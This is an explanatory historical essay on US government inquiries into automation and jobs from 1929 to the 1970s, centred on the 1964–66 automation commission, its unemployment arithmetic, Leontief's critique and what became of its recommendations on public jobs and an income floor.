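# Government inquiries into automation and other feared technologies: what they concluded, what lasted and what proved accurate

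## The forecasts that governments were asked to judge, 1929–1964

Since the 1920s, governments have repeatedly appointed people to judge forecasts about new technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, forecasters warned that automatic machinery would put millions out of work. Others gave similar warnings about the microchip in the late 1970s and artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s, when some also warned that AI could escape human control. Officials responded with one-off commissions, permanent offices that advised legislatures, and statistical series, some of which agencies still publish. Many of the older forecasts were for dates that have now passed, so anyone can check the predictions and the advice that officials drew from them.

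The United States held several of the earliest inquiries, and nearly all of them centered on the same argument among economists about how machines affect the number of jobs.

### Displaced workers and the total number of jobs

Everyone in the debate accepted that machines displace workers. The railway town of Altoona, Pennsylvania, had persistent unemployment after American railways replaced steam engines with diesels. They disagreed about whether such losses add up to technological unemployment (joblessness that arises because machines or methods need fewer workers) on a national scale, or whether jobs elsewhere in the economy offset them.

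Machines reduce total employment only when output grows more slowly than productivity, which is output per hour of work. If both rise by 3 per cent in a year, employers need the same hours of work as before. If productivity rises by 3 per cent and output by only 1 per cent, they need about 2 per cent fewer.

The optimists thought governments could make total spending on goods and services, which economists call aggregate demand, keep pace with what the country could produce. The economist Wassily Leontief set out their reasoning, which came from Keynes, in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. Better technology raises the amount a fully employed workforce can produce. If households and firms spend too little to buy it all, the government can fill the gap with its own spending. If they try to buy more than the country can make, prices rise and the government can spend less or tax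 more. On this account, machines affect which jobs exist but not how many, because the number depends on aggregate demand.

Others replied that new jobs do not help people who live in the wrong place or lack the right skills. Unemployment that persists for these reasons is called structural. Ben Seligman, research director of the retail clerks' union, made this case in Commentary's *Automation and the State* (1964). That year's tax cut was supposed to generate an extra thirty billion dollars of demand, but Seligman doubted that it would do much for unemployed miners or laid-off packinghouse workers. He argued that the industries that had shed them, such as steel, cars and food processing, were mature and unlikely to expand enough to take them back. The president's Council of Economic Advisers, however, had told the Senate that a free labour market had a proven capacity to match workers with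 jobs.

Leontief did not accept that managing demand well would solve the problem. He pointed out that David Ricardo had abandoned the same optimistic view in 1821, after concluding that machinery could do lasting harm to labourers. Leontief's own example was the horse. The United States had some twenty million horses in 1910, and their "output" of oats per head had been rising for years. Then came cars, trucks and tractors, and no amount of extra spending could have saved the horses' jobs, because machines did the same work better and more cheaply. People, unlike horses, can retrain and vote, and Leontief granted that a democracy would never let them suffer the same fate. But the example shows that the optimists were assuming there would always be enough work that people could do at a competitive cost. If that assumption failed, Leontief thought, the question would become how to divide income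 between workers and the owners of machines.

### What the early inquiries concluded

In 1929 a committee of the Conference on Unemployment, under Herbert Hoover as Secretary of Commerce, published *Recent Economic Changes*, a two-volume survey of how the American economy had developed since the First World War. The committee concluded that consumers' wants were almost insatiable, so rising output would continue to find buyers. The stock market crashed that autumn, and for most of the next decade the economy had too few buyers. In 1966 Leontief still considered the survey unsurpassed in thoroughness and clarity, but its careful measurement of the recent past had given the committee no warning of the slump.

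During the Depression, federal researchers began to measure productivity industry by industry. Economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private institute, treated technological unemployment as a question that evidence could settle. They asked whether the employment histories of individual workers showed that technical improvement typically brought at least a temporary rise in unemployment.

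Congress took up automation in 1955, when the word was still too new for standard dictionaries. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report, which had a legal duty to study employment, told a subcommittee under Representative Wright Patman to examine automation's effect on long-run employment and investment. Over nine days it heard more than twenty witnesses, including union presidents, machine-tool makers and John I. Snyder, the president of U.S. Industries. The subcommittee wanted to know how many workers automation would displace, how it would affect purchasing power, who would receive the gains, and how small firms and private investment would fare.

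The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) reached calm conclusions. It expected automation to affect only a small fraction of the labour force directly, and new service work, such as television repair, to offset far more of the job losses than building the machines would. The members worried most about a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled labour. They called for no broad new economic legislation, since they considered the Employment Act of 1946 sufficient, but they asked for better statistics on productivity and occupational shifts and promised to review the subject regularly. Later readers tended to forget that the members qualified their conclusions by noting that employment was high and warning that a recession might greatly magnify the pains of adjustment.

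The recession of 1960–61 tested that condition. President Kennedy had asked his Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy to consider automation among several topics, and it reported in January 1962. Its members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Henry Ford II and Thomas Watson of IBM. The full text is in the appendix to the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). The members agreed that automation had caused some unemployment, but that nobody could isolate how much with the data then available. They listed nine complicating factors, including the recession, the postwar baby boom reaching working age, foreign competition and racial discrimination. They rejected the idea that automation necessarily caused continuing unemployment, and put faster economic growth first among eleven recommendations, ahead of retraining and better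 unemployment insurance. Five union leaders added a footnote saying that the country would have to shorten the working week if unemployment did not fall substantially soon.

Arthur Burns, the president of the NBER, dissented. He complained that the committee had not tried to measure the different causes of unemployment, yet left the impression that technology was a major one, which he knew of no evidence for. He also predicted that articulate groups would claim the committee's authority whatever qualifications it had included. Seligman's article partly bears this out. He told readers that the committee had recognised rising unemployment as the net effect of technology, when it had blamed the combined effect of higher output per worker, a growing labour force "and of other factors".

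The last and largest of the early inquiries was led by Senator Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania. In October 1963 his Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower was taking evidence on how the country trained and used its workers (*Nation's manpower revolution*, 1963), and it went on to consider several bills for a national commission on automation. The subcommittee recommended an active employment policy in *Toward full employment* (1964), but the attached minority and individual views show that its members still disagreed. The evidence varied in quality. Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, testified in July 1964 that the country was throwing 250,000 to 300,000 boys and girls a year onto "a human slag heap" because machines were taking over unskilled work. When Clark pressed him, Wirtz explained that the figure was a projection from juvenile delinquency and school dropout rates. Congress created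 the Automation Commission the following month.

### Forty thousand jobs a week

The historian McGee writes in *Confronting Automation* that an "automation panic" was growing in the press and among the public in the mid-1960s, and that the advice the Johnson administration sought from economists was heavily contested.

Snyder, whose company built automated machinery, maintained that automation was eliminating about 40,000 American jobs a week. On 1 May 1964 the *Pacific Tribune*, a Communist weekly in Vancouver, ran an article, *Looking to the Future*, according to which Snyder had repeated "an earlier estimate" of this size the year before. The claim therefore dates from 1963 at the latest. The article contains no calculation. Nor does Robinson (1965), in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a piece for the Detroit Free Press, which calls Snyder one of the most widely quoted proponents of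 the figure and states that Snyder had no meaningful statistics to support it. So the trail leads back to Snyder's word and stops there. (Snyder later had a seat on the Automation Commission and died in April 1965, according to its report, *Technology and the American Economy*.)

Part of Snyder's claim could not be counted because it included "silent firings", people whom employers would have hired if a machine had not taken the job first. Payroll records don't show them. The visible part was also hard to count. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, observed that people often used "automation" as a synonym for displacement, when a machine might instead remove parts of several jobs or require a new mix of skills.

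Snyder's forty thousand a week comes to 2.08 million a year, which is suspiciously close to the results of a different calculation. Leon Greenberg, who ran productivity research at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), wrote in a paper for Clark's subcommittee that productivity was growing at about 3 per cent a year and the private economy employed about 60 million people, so output had to grow enough to support 1.8 million additional jobs a year or unemployment would rise. Seligman did the same sum with a more recent productivity figure of 3.6 per cent and got 2.1 million. Snyder's number falls between the two and may well have come from a similar multiplication, though nobody documented one. If it did, it is the number of workers who would no longer have been needed if output had stayed the same as the year before. But output grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1957 and 1962, and total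 employment rose slightly.

Greenberg also attempted a direct count. The BLS compared employment in 200 manufacturing industries in 1957 and 1961. Output had risen by 7.8 per cent and output per production-worker hour by 17.7 per cent, while the number of production workers had fallen by 8.4 per cent, or a net 1.1 million. The industries that lost workers had lost 1.32 million in total. Greenberg associated 576,000 of those losses with falling output and 747,000 with rising productivity. The losses associated with productivity averaged about 187,000 a year, roughly one-eleventh of Snyder's figure.

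The comparison is a little unfair to Snyder, who was talking about the whole economy. The Advisory Committee had counted 1.6 million workers leaving farms since 1950, perhaps 140,000 a year, and offices were losing clerks as well. Greenberg also warned that industry totals over four years hide many of the job gains and losses inside individual plants. Even with the farm losses added, the total is only about a sixth of Snyder's figure, and farm workers left for other reasons too.

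The rest of the gap comes from the difference between gross job losses and the net change in employment. Robinson reported that 1.5 to 2 million American jobs disappeared every year, for reasons that included bankruptcies, obsolete factories and customers switching brands of breakfast food. Employers created 2.5 to 3.5 million jobs a year, and the net gain in 1964 was about 1.5 million. Quoting only the losses, and attributing them all to automation, can give the impression that employment is falling when it is growing.

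| Figure | Jobs a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder's claim, in Robinson | 2.08 million | Jobs lost to automation, including hires that never happened |
| Seligman, in Commentary | 2.1 million | New jobs needed to offset productivity growth of 3.6 per cent |
| Greenberg, for the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower | 1.8 million | New jobs needed to offset productivity growth of 3 per cent |
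| Gross losses, in Robinson | 1.5–2 million | Jobs that disappeared for any reason |
| Gross gains, in Robinson | 2.5–3.5 million | Jobs that employers created |
| Greenberg, for the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower | 187,000 | Factory production jobs lost in association with higher productivity, 1957–61 |

Careful numbers lost their labels too. Robinson printed the 187,000 but gave the period as 1950 to 1960.

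Gross losses still mattered. Snyder argued that the people who lost their jobs were usually those least able to move: older, unskilled and badly paid. A net gain of 1.5 million jobs does not help a 58-year-old packinghouse worker if the openings are for computer salesmen in another state. But the evidence up to 1965 went against the larger fear, that total employment would shrink. Forecasters in 1957 and 1958 had expected unemployment of 10 per cent by 1965. By February of that year it was below 5 per cent, and manufacturers had added more than a million production workers in three years. These figures supported the Council of Economic Advisers' position more than Seligman's.

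### Kinds of body, and what counts as success

At the July 1964 hearing Clark pointed out that automation would need study for the foreseeable future, but the proposed commission would close in January 1966. The same problem has come up with every such body since. He thought a permanent agency would suit the task better, but said Congress was "usually pretty allergic" to creating those. He also worried that officials would answer every proposal in the meantime by saying they had better wait for the commission. Wirtz wanted the deadline because it would put pressure on the members, and he assured Clark that the Department of Labor had the staff to continue the work afterwards.

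The two of them were weighing a temporary commission, which answers set questions and dissolves once it has reported, against a standing office, whose permanent staff produce assessments on request or as part of a planned programme. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995, was a standing office. For the years after 1966, Wirtz had in mind something closer to a statistical programme, a regular official series of measurements or projections made by a stable method. The BLS employment projections are the main American example. Governments have also used expert panels, in which specialists review existing research and report what it supports. Bodies do not always fit one type. Kennedy's Advisory Committee sat for years like a standing office, but union leaders and company heads made its judgments.

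An inquiry can last in four ways. The body may survive, someone may still issue its product, a recommendation may have become law, or people may still use its data. One body can meet one of these tests and fail the others, so survival alone is a poor measure, especially for a temporary commission, which Congress meant to dissolve. The 1929 committee, for example, was long gone when Leontief held up its volumes as a model. Influence on law is the hardest to establish. The Advisory Committee recommended public support for retraining in January 1962, and Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act that year, but the idea had other backers, and the order of events does not prove that the committee made the difference.

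"Accurate" can also mean that a forecast got the direction, the size or the cause right. Snyder was right about the direction of factory work between 1957 and 1961, when production jobs fell, but the forecast was far too large as a measure of automation's effect. As for the cause, Greenberg associated more than two-fifths of the losses in shrinking industries with falling output, which need not be caused by machines.

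Projections need a different test, because they hold only if their stated assumptions hold. The Department of Labor projected that, unless something reduced the dropout rate, about 7 million of the young people entering the labour force in the 1960s would not have finished high school. If schools had kept more pupils and the number had come out lower, the projection would not have been wrong. A fair judge first checks whether the assumptions held, then whether the projection did better than a naive model, a simple rule such as "things go on as they are". That rule can be hard to beat. Productivity grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1947 and 1960, by Robinson's figures, and a forecaster in 1960 who assumed the same rate would continue would have been off by half a percentage point over the next few years.

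## The US automation commission of 1964–66

The commission's fourteen members spent 1965 trying to determine whether machines or weak demand had caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. In February 1966 all of them, including three union presidents and the heads of several technology companies, signed a report that blamed weak demand. They disagreed about working hours, economic planning and how worried the country should be. They agreed on unemployment partly because of what they chose to measure and what they left out.

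### The brief, the members and the evidence

In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* of March 1964, President Johnson asked Congress for a commission to seek the greatest benefit from new technology with the least harm to workers. Congress already had several proposals. One bill before the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower called for twenty-five members, including six senior officials such as the Secretary of Labor, and another called for fourteen, with four seats for members of Congress and four for federal agencies. *Public Law 88-444* (1964) instead created a commission of fourteen people from outside the government, at least four of them drawn equally from labour and management. A separate committee of ten department and agency heads advised the commission and helped it get information.

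Congress asked the commission to assess the past and likely pace of technological change, and to identify the industries, occupations and places that would lose jobs in the next ten years. The commission also had to identify community needs that new technology might meet and recommend legislation. It had a budget of at most $1 million and a deadline of 1 January 1966. Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August 1964 but did not appoint the members until December, and the Senate confirmed them in late January 1965. They then met for two days a month.

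The chairman, Howard Bowen, was president of the University of Iowa. He and Robert Solow of MIT were the only economists in the group. Daniel Bell was a sociologist and Benjamin Aaron a specialist in labour law. The union members were Walter Reuther of the car workers, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes of the machinists. The business members were Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power and John Snyder, who had made the claim about forty thousand jobs a week. The other members were Whitney Young of the National Urban League, Anna Rosenberg Hoffman and Robert Ryan. The New York Times printed the full list, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*.

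Snyder died after only a few meetings, so the member best known for a high estimate of job losses had no part in the final text. Thomas Watson of IBM replaced him in July 1965. Watson had already served with Reuther on Kennedy's Advisory Committee, which had reached a similar view of automation in 1962. He dissociated himself from any recommendation that involved computers, because IBM made and sold them. This excluded him from a proposal for a computerised job-matching service, but not from the findings on how fast machines were changing work, in which IBM had at least as much interest.

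Garth Mangum ran a staff of about two dozen, around half of them clerical, in offices that the Department of Labor provided. His deputy for employment questions, Frazier Kellogg, had worked for Senator Clark's subcommittee. Much of the evidence came from outside experts and government agencies, whose studies fill most of six appendix volumes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1966) alone supplied 185 pages on future jobs. The commissioners published all of these studies without endorsing any, so they could use whichever findings persuaded them.

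Bell, a member of the commission, published an article called *The Bogey of Automation* in August 1965, about halfway through the commission's work. Ludwig (1966) thought that commentators were dismissing people with doubts about automation as gullible, and complained that dozens of articles had appeared as soon as Johnson appointed the commission.

### Had technology speeded up?

Some of the forecasts before the commission were extreme. The economist Robert Heilbroner had warned that machines were gradually making human labour redundant. In *Technology and the American Economy* the commissioners rejected the idea that the country was close to producing so much that paid work would become obsolete. They also rejected the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems. They admitted that they could not tell whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone, so they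 looked at output per hour of work, reasoning that any technological change big enough to disturb the whole economy would probably show up there.

Output per hour in the private economy grew by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by about 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of that acceleration came from farming, and outside agriculture the rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The earlier period also included the Depression. The commissioners still thought the change was substantial. Output per hour doubles in about 36 years at 2 per cent growth and in about 24 years at 3 per cent, and they considered this enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing.

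After Bell relied on productivity figures in his article, a reader objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had given them too much authority. The letter quoted Solomon Fabricant, whom it called the father of the current measures, as writing in 1965 that the problem of measuring technological change was still unsolved. The commissioners granted that output per hour also depends on education, health and equipment. American workers were becoming better educated and better equipped, so technology alone accounted for only part of the rise in output per hour.

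The commissioners concluded that the pace of change had increased and might increase further, but that no "sharp break" had occurred or was likely in the next decade. That forecast proved accurate. In the 1970s, American productivity growth slowed sharply instead of accelerating.

### From discovery to market

The commissioners then asked how long a discovery takes to reach the market, because that delay limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for them and divided the delay into two parts. The incubation period runs from the basic discovery until someone recognises its commercial potential and commits money. Commercial development runs from then until the product goes on sale.

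| Period | Incubation, years | Commercial development, years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Edwin Mansfield's study covered 12 innovations in four industries, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. The average lag between invention and first use was 14 years, and half the firms in an industry took another one to 15 years to follow. He found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than they used to. The commissioners wrote that his estimates were not very different from Lynn's, which is true of Lynn's post-war figure. But several of Mansfield's innovations dated from the 1920s or earlier, periods for which Lynn found lags of 24 or 37 years.

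Lynn's trend is weaker than it looks. He included only innovations whose commercial development had begun by 1950, so the row for 1945–64 covers at most six years of new starts and probably a handful of products. The type of product mattered about as much as the date. Consumer products took an average of 20 years and industrial ones 34, while innovations developed with federal money took 19 years and privately funded ones 31. If the 1945–64 group contained more consumer goods or more government projects, the average would have fallen even if nothing had sped up. PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976) tabulates what appear to be the same 20 innovations and warns that the incubation periods varied so widely that the averages matter little.

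Later studies did not confirm that the lag between invention and market was shrinking. *From Invention to Commercialization* (Klein, 1977) describes research by the Battelle institute on nine innovations, which took 18 years on average. The three completed since 1960 averaged 19 years, and one of them, the heart pacemaker, took 32. Battelle found no evidence that the lag was getting shorter. *Formative Phases* (2016) cites work by Agarwal and Bayus on 30 American products, which took an average of 30 years to get from invention to market and another 14 before sales took off. The samples are small and the definitions differ, so these studies don't prove that the lag stayed the same, but they leave the claim that it shrank without much support.

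The commissioners used Lynn's and Mansfield's work to look ahead ten years. They wrote that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps five more to have a large effect on the economy. They therefore thought it safe to conclude that most technologies that would have a significant effect by 1975 were already in "a readily identifiable stage of commercial development".

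Lynn's post-war averages only just support the commissioners' claim that they could see ten years ahead. A product that took five years to develop and five years to spread had to enter development by 1965 to matter in 1975. One that moved faster could have started later, and the commissioners could have missed it. If the lags were longer, as Agarwal and Bayus found, the claim is much safer. It is therefore stronger if the commissioners were wrong that innovation was speeding up.

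The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, is a good test of the commissioners' claim. Intel put the first one on sale in November 1971, after about two years of work that began with an order from a Japanese calculator company. Nobody was developing one commercially in February 1966, so no list of identifiable technologies could have included it. But it had little effect on the economy by 1975, so the claim holds. If it took the five years that the commissioners allowed for a new product to spread, its effect would have become large in 1976, about a year after the period their claim covered.

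The commissioners also knew more about the underlying technology than this suggests. Engineers at two companies, one of them Haggerty's Texas Instruments, had invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, and the commission had paid for a study of computers that control industrial processes. The commissioners would have had to foresee that a processor would become cheap enough to put inside a cash register. Counting from the integrated circuit, the whole process took about 12 or 13 years, close to Lynn's average, but the last stage took two years rather than Lynn's five.

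A ten-year outlook could be right about nearly everything within its period and still miss the technology that set off the next round of public inquiries, in 1978. The National Academies' *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy* (1987) helps explain why missing it did less damage than one might expect. It concluded that technological change is often hard to predict but usually affects employment gradually.

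### The unemployment arithmetic

The commission's finding on unemployment starts from simple accounting, which compares the growth of output with the growth of productivity and then allows for a growing labour force and shorter hours. The unemployment rate stays the same only when:

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − rate at which hours fall

If output grows faster than this, unemployment falls. If it grows more slowly, unemployment rises.

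Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.5 per cent. The commissioners put the usual fall in hours at 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year. They wrote that 0.4 points more output growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. Using their long-run productivity trend for the whole economy, 2.8 per cent, in the formula gives a much bigger gap. Their figure is smaller because they assumed, in a footnote, that productivity would have grown no faster than it actually did. They didn't give the actual rate, but it can be calculated from their other numbers.

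| Per cent a year, 1953–60 | With recorded productivity | With trend productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.65 | 2.8 |
| Plus growth of the labour force | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Less fall in hours | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Output growth needed | 2.8 | 3.95 |
| Actual output growth | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Shortfall | 0.4 | 1.55 |

The unemployment rate gives a rough check on the smaller shortfall. It rose from 2.9 per cent in 1953 to 5.6 per cent in 1960, which is just under 0.4 points a year. The commissioners' figure is therefore close to a restatement of the rise in unemployment that they wanted to explain. (Their own table of annual hours shows a faster decline in these years, about 0.6 per cent. With that figure recorded productivity growth comes to 1.9 per cent, and the shortfall at trend productivity to 1.3 points.)

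The correct shortfall depends on how faster growth would have affected productivity. When orders pick up, firms can usually produce more with their existing staff and machines before they need to hire. This fits the years after 1960, when output grew by 4.6 per cent a year and employment by about 1.6 per cent. Output per worker therefore grew by about 3 per cent a year, compared with 1.3 per cent in 1953–60. In a stronger 1950s economy, productivity would probably also have grown faster, and output would have needed to grow by closer to 4 per cent a year than 2.8.

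That is still less than the economy achieved in 1947–53 or 1960–65, so the commissioners were entitled to say that better policy could have prevented the rise in unemployment. Their claim that this would not have been difficult is harder to accept, because they had noted in the same chapter that the economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5 per cent a year for long.

The implied productivity figure also contradicts the chapter's explanation of the persistent unemployment of the late 1950s. The commissioners attributed it partly to productivity rising faster than usual, but on their own numbers productivity rose more slowly than usual between 1953 and 1960. This mistake hid good evidence for their main conclusion, because output per hour should have jumped if automation had been replacing workers at an unprecedented rate.

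The commissioners acknowledged that accounting of this kind cannot show which item caused the unemployment. They noted that unemployment would also have risen more slowly if productivity or the labour force had grown more slowly, or if hours had fallen faster. They rejected holding back productivity as "utterly self-defeating" and concluded that slow growth in demand had to be treated as the cause and faster growth as the remedy. Their finding that demand was responsible was therefore partly a decision about which of these factors the government should change. Union leaders and company heads could both sign it because it did not require holding back automation.

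Johnson had specifically asked the commission to consider how long people should work. After long debate, its members reported that they had reached no agreement, and they decided unanimously not to describe their differences. This was a large omission, because several union leaders on Kennedy's committee had wanted a shorter working week if unemployment stayed high. The commission's unanimity on unemployment therefore covers three of the four items in the equation, but not working hours.

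The commissioners accepted that machines put people out of work, but they argued that technology helped to determine who became unemployed, while demand determined how many and for how long. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year, and between a third and a half of those had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Farming was the worst case. Since 1947, farm output per hour had risen by 5.7 per cent a year while total farm output had risen by only 1.4 per cent, and the number of people working on farms had dropped from 8.2 million to 4.8 million.

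For the following decade, the same formula meant that output had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year just to keep unemployment where it was, given trend productivity growth of 2.8 per cent and labour-force growth of 1.9 per cent, less the fall in hours. In an exchange of letters with Bell, Leon Keyserling, who had chaired President Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, disputed Bell's view that growth of 5.5 or 6 per cent was far beyond the economy as then organised. Keyserling thought it would take better policies, but no fundamental change in the economy.

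For the commission's outlook for 1975, the commissioners told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to assume that the government would keep demand growing, and the agency based its figures on 3 per cent unemployment. The projection could suggest which occupations would grow, but because it assumed low unemployment, it could not test whether machines would put people out of work.

### The comments in small type

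Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Hoffman and Young, agreed with most of the report but wrote that it lacked urgency. They stressed that productivity was growing more than 50 per cent faster than before the war. That is correct for the whole private economy, but without farming it was growing only about 25 per cent faster. They thought the problems could be solved economically and the obstacles were political. Sporn, joined by Haggerty, complained that the report gave too little credit to technology. He saw automation as the "logical extension" of two centuries of progress that had made Americans richer than any other people.

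Five members thought the report too calm and two thought it too gloomy, but nobody in either group disputed the finding about demand. The commissioners disagreed more sharply about what to do next. They had suggested a national body of private citizens to monitor social change and discuss national goals, without endorsing any particular form. Sporn accepted occasional temporary commissions, but thought that giving this task to one official agency would be "the denial of the essence of a free society". The three union presidents, with Bell and Young, wanted to go much further and set up democratic national economic planning, which they insisted would involve no compulsion. Clark had asked in 1964 whether the work needed a permanent body, and the commissioners were no closer to an answer than Congress had been.

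### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief admired many of the recommendations, but in The New York Review of Books he accused the commissioners of seeking agreement at any cost and so avoiding the most important questions. This criticism is harder to dismiss than his claim that they had carefully kept the term "technological unemployment" out of the report. The term appears in the opening paragraph of their chapter on unemployment.

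He extended his horse example to criticize the commission, imagining a National (Horse) Commission that reported in 1907, just as cars were appearing. Its staff would have projected past growth in jobs and oats forward, calculated how much demand had to grow to keep every horse busy, and perhaps predicted more farm work, because nobody had yet seen a tractor. Once tractors arrived, measured output per horse would have soared because farms were producing more with fewer horses. Horses that asked for more oats because of those figures would only have lost their jobs sooner.

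This challenges the commission's method. The commissioners had looked for a technological revolution in output per hour and found none. But in Leontief's story, the productivity figures jump only once the horses are already leaving the fields, so steady figures in 1907 would not have been a reason for reassurance.

The commissioners could reply that Congress had asked them only about the next ten years, and that they had said they would not attempt the distant future. Leontief's example of horses supports them more than he may have intended. The number of horses was still rising in 1907 and fell slowly at first, so a ten-year forecast from that year would not have been badly wrong. But a sentence such as "technology eliminates jobs, not work" makes it easy for readers to mistake a ten-year finding for a permanent one.

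Leontief also thought the commissioners should have asked how national income would be divided between labour and capital. In his fable, horses that owned stocks and bonds kept prospering after the draft animals lost their work. The commissioners did discuss poverty and recommended a minimum family income, which Leontief thought could by itself offset any loss in labour's share. But they presented it as help for people who could not earn enough, and did not consider that labour in general might lose its bargaining power.

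### What 4 per cent unemployment proved

Unemployment was 5.1 per cent when Congress passed the law creating the commission and 4.0 per cent when the commissioners finished. They called this fall the best evidence that economic growth could offset rising productivity and a growing labour force.

The fall in unemployment during 1965 was good evidence against the alarming forecasts. If machines had already made millions of workers unemployable, unemployment should have stayed high as the economy expanded. The fall also counted against the view of some economists that the unemployed lacked the skills for the available jobs. The rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 per cent among high-school graduates, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. The commissioners explained this by comparing the labour market to a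 queue, in which employers start with the applicants they like best and reach the back only when they need more people. Seligman had doubted that the tax cut would help laid-off miners and packinghouse workers much. The figures do not follow particular miners and omit people who had stopped looking for work, but the least educated as a group clearly gained the most.

The evidence that the tax cut itself lowered unemployment is weaker. Unemployment stood at 5.4 per cent when the cuts began in early 1964 and was just under 5 per cent a year later. Most of the remaining fall came during 1965, as the United States sent large numbers of troops to Vietnam and military orders rose. The draft also took young men out of the civilian labour force. A fall in unemployment driven by military spending still supports the view that demand determines unemployment, but it is weak evidence that a government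 can keep unemployment low in peacetime. The commissioners saw this difficulty and urged that the country never again let wartime prosperity give way to peacetime unemployment.

A fall over two years is also weak evidence that unemployment can stay low. Leontief noted that the commissioners had not explained how to stop wages and prices from absorbing the extra spending. The government had asked that wages rise by no more than 3.2 per cent in any industry, and many recent contracts had gone well beyond that. The commissioners acknowledged the first signs of inflation but still wanted unemployment at 3.5 per cent or below by the beginning of 1967. The annual average did not fall to 3.5 per cent until 1969, when consumer prices were rising by more than 5 per cent a year.

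## What became of the commission's recommendations

Congress or the president later took steps resembling most of the commission's main recommendations. This does not show that the commission caused them, because it had borrowed many of its ideas. A resemblance is good evidence of the commission's influence if the later law copies a detail that only the commissioners had proposed, or if someone who worked on the report later worked on the law. It is poor evidence if the idea already had a sponsor, or if a recession would explain the law just as well.

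The commissioners also published at a bad time, after unemployment had fallen and much of the alarm had gone with it. In 2014, a writer on the economics blog Conversable Economist thought their description of the problem sounded modern but their remedies sounded fairly extreme.

### Public jobs

The commissioners wanted the government to be an "employer of last resort". Extra spending first helps the workers employers most want to hire, so *Technology and the American Economy* also proposed creating jobs for people whom employers would not hire even in a boom. Congress would spend perhaps $2 billion at first to create about 500,000 full-time jobs, and would enlarge the programme each year for five years. That comes to $4,000 a job. A full year at the minimum wage paid roughly $2,500, so the remaining $1,500 or so would have to cover training, supervision and any higher wages.

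The commission thought hospitals, schools, parks and other public services could use 5.3 million people with limited skills, more than the number of unemployed people in 1964. The estimate came from "various unpublished sources", so readers could not check it. Under the commission's conditions, local governments would have to treat the recruits as regular employees, pay them at least the federal minimum wage (with a possible exception for the young), and not use the money to replace existing staff.

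Congress paid for public jobs under the Emergency Employment Act of 1971 and then under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA) of 1973. The 1971 money became available only when national unemployment reached 4.5 per cent, so the programme was mainly a remedy for recessions, whereas the commissioners had wanted one that would also run in good times. After the recession of 1974–75 Congress expanded the CETA jobs, and by 1978 about 750,000 people held them, 50 per cent more than the commissioners had proposed to start with. Some local governments used federal money to pay existing workers, which the commissioners had warned against. Many of the early jobs went to people who could probably have found work elsewhere. Congress ended the jobs in 1981 and replaced CETA the following year.

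The two recessions are enough to explain these laws without the commission's influence. The commissioners themselves said the idea was not new. The New Deal had employed people on public works, and the Neighborhood Youth Corps was already creating jobs for young people. Congress came closest to the commission's design in 1978, twelve years after the report, when it reserved some CETA jobs for poor people who had been out of work for months. The CETA jobs ended three years later.

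### An income floor

In his review in The New York Review of Books, Leontief called the negative income tax the most radical of the commission's proposals. Under it, families above a certain income pay tax and those below it receive a payment. The commissioners wanted it because existing welfare payments fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned, which amounted to a 100 per cent tax on earnings. Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty received any public assistance.

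In its summary, the commission recommended that economic security "be guaranteed by a floor under family income", but in the chapter on income it asked Congress only to give the idea "serious study".

The schemes would have cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. The cheapest would have paid families 14 per cent of their unused tax exemptions and deductions. In the commissioners' example, a family of five paid no tax whether its income was $500 or $3,500. At $500, it therefore had at least $3,000 in unused allowances and would have received at least $420, leaving it with less than $1,000 to live on for the year. Closing half the gap between poor families' incomes and the poverty line would have cost $5 billion to $8 billion.

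A scheme that fully closed the gap would have faced a problem that the commissioners did not work through. They wanted to bring families up to a minimum, keep work worthwhile and pay only the poor. If the minimum is $3,000 and the government takes back 50 cents of each dollar earned, payments continue until a family earns $6,000, twice the minimum. If the government takes back the full dollar, payments stop at $3,000, but a family gains nothing by working unless it earns more than that. The only other option is to lower the minimum.

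President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families in his Family Assistance Plan of 1969. A family of four with no income would have received $1,600 a year. The payment would have fallen by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned above $720, ending when earnings reached $3,920, close to the poverty line. The House passed the plan in 1970 and again in 1971. In the Senate, conservatives thought it would discourage work and many liberals thought $1,600 was too little. Congress dropped the plan in 1972, but that year it created a national minimum income for the elderly, blind and disabled. The earned income tax credit followed in 1975, initially worth up to $400 a year to low-paid parents. It is a kind of negative tax, but it does not guarantee a minimum income, because a family with no earnings gets nothing.

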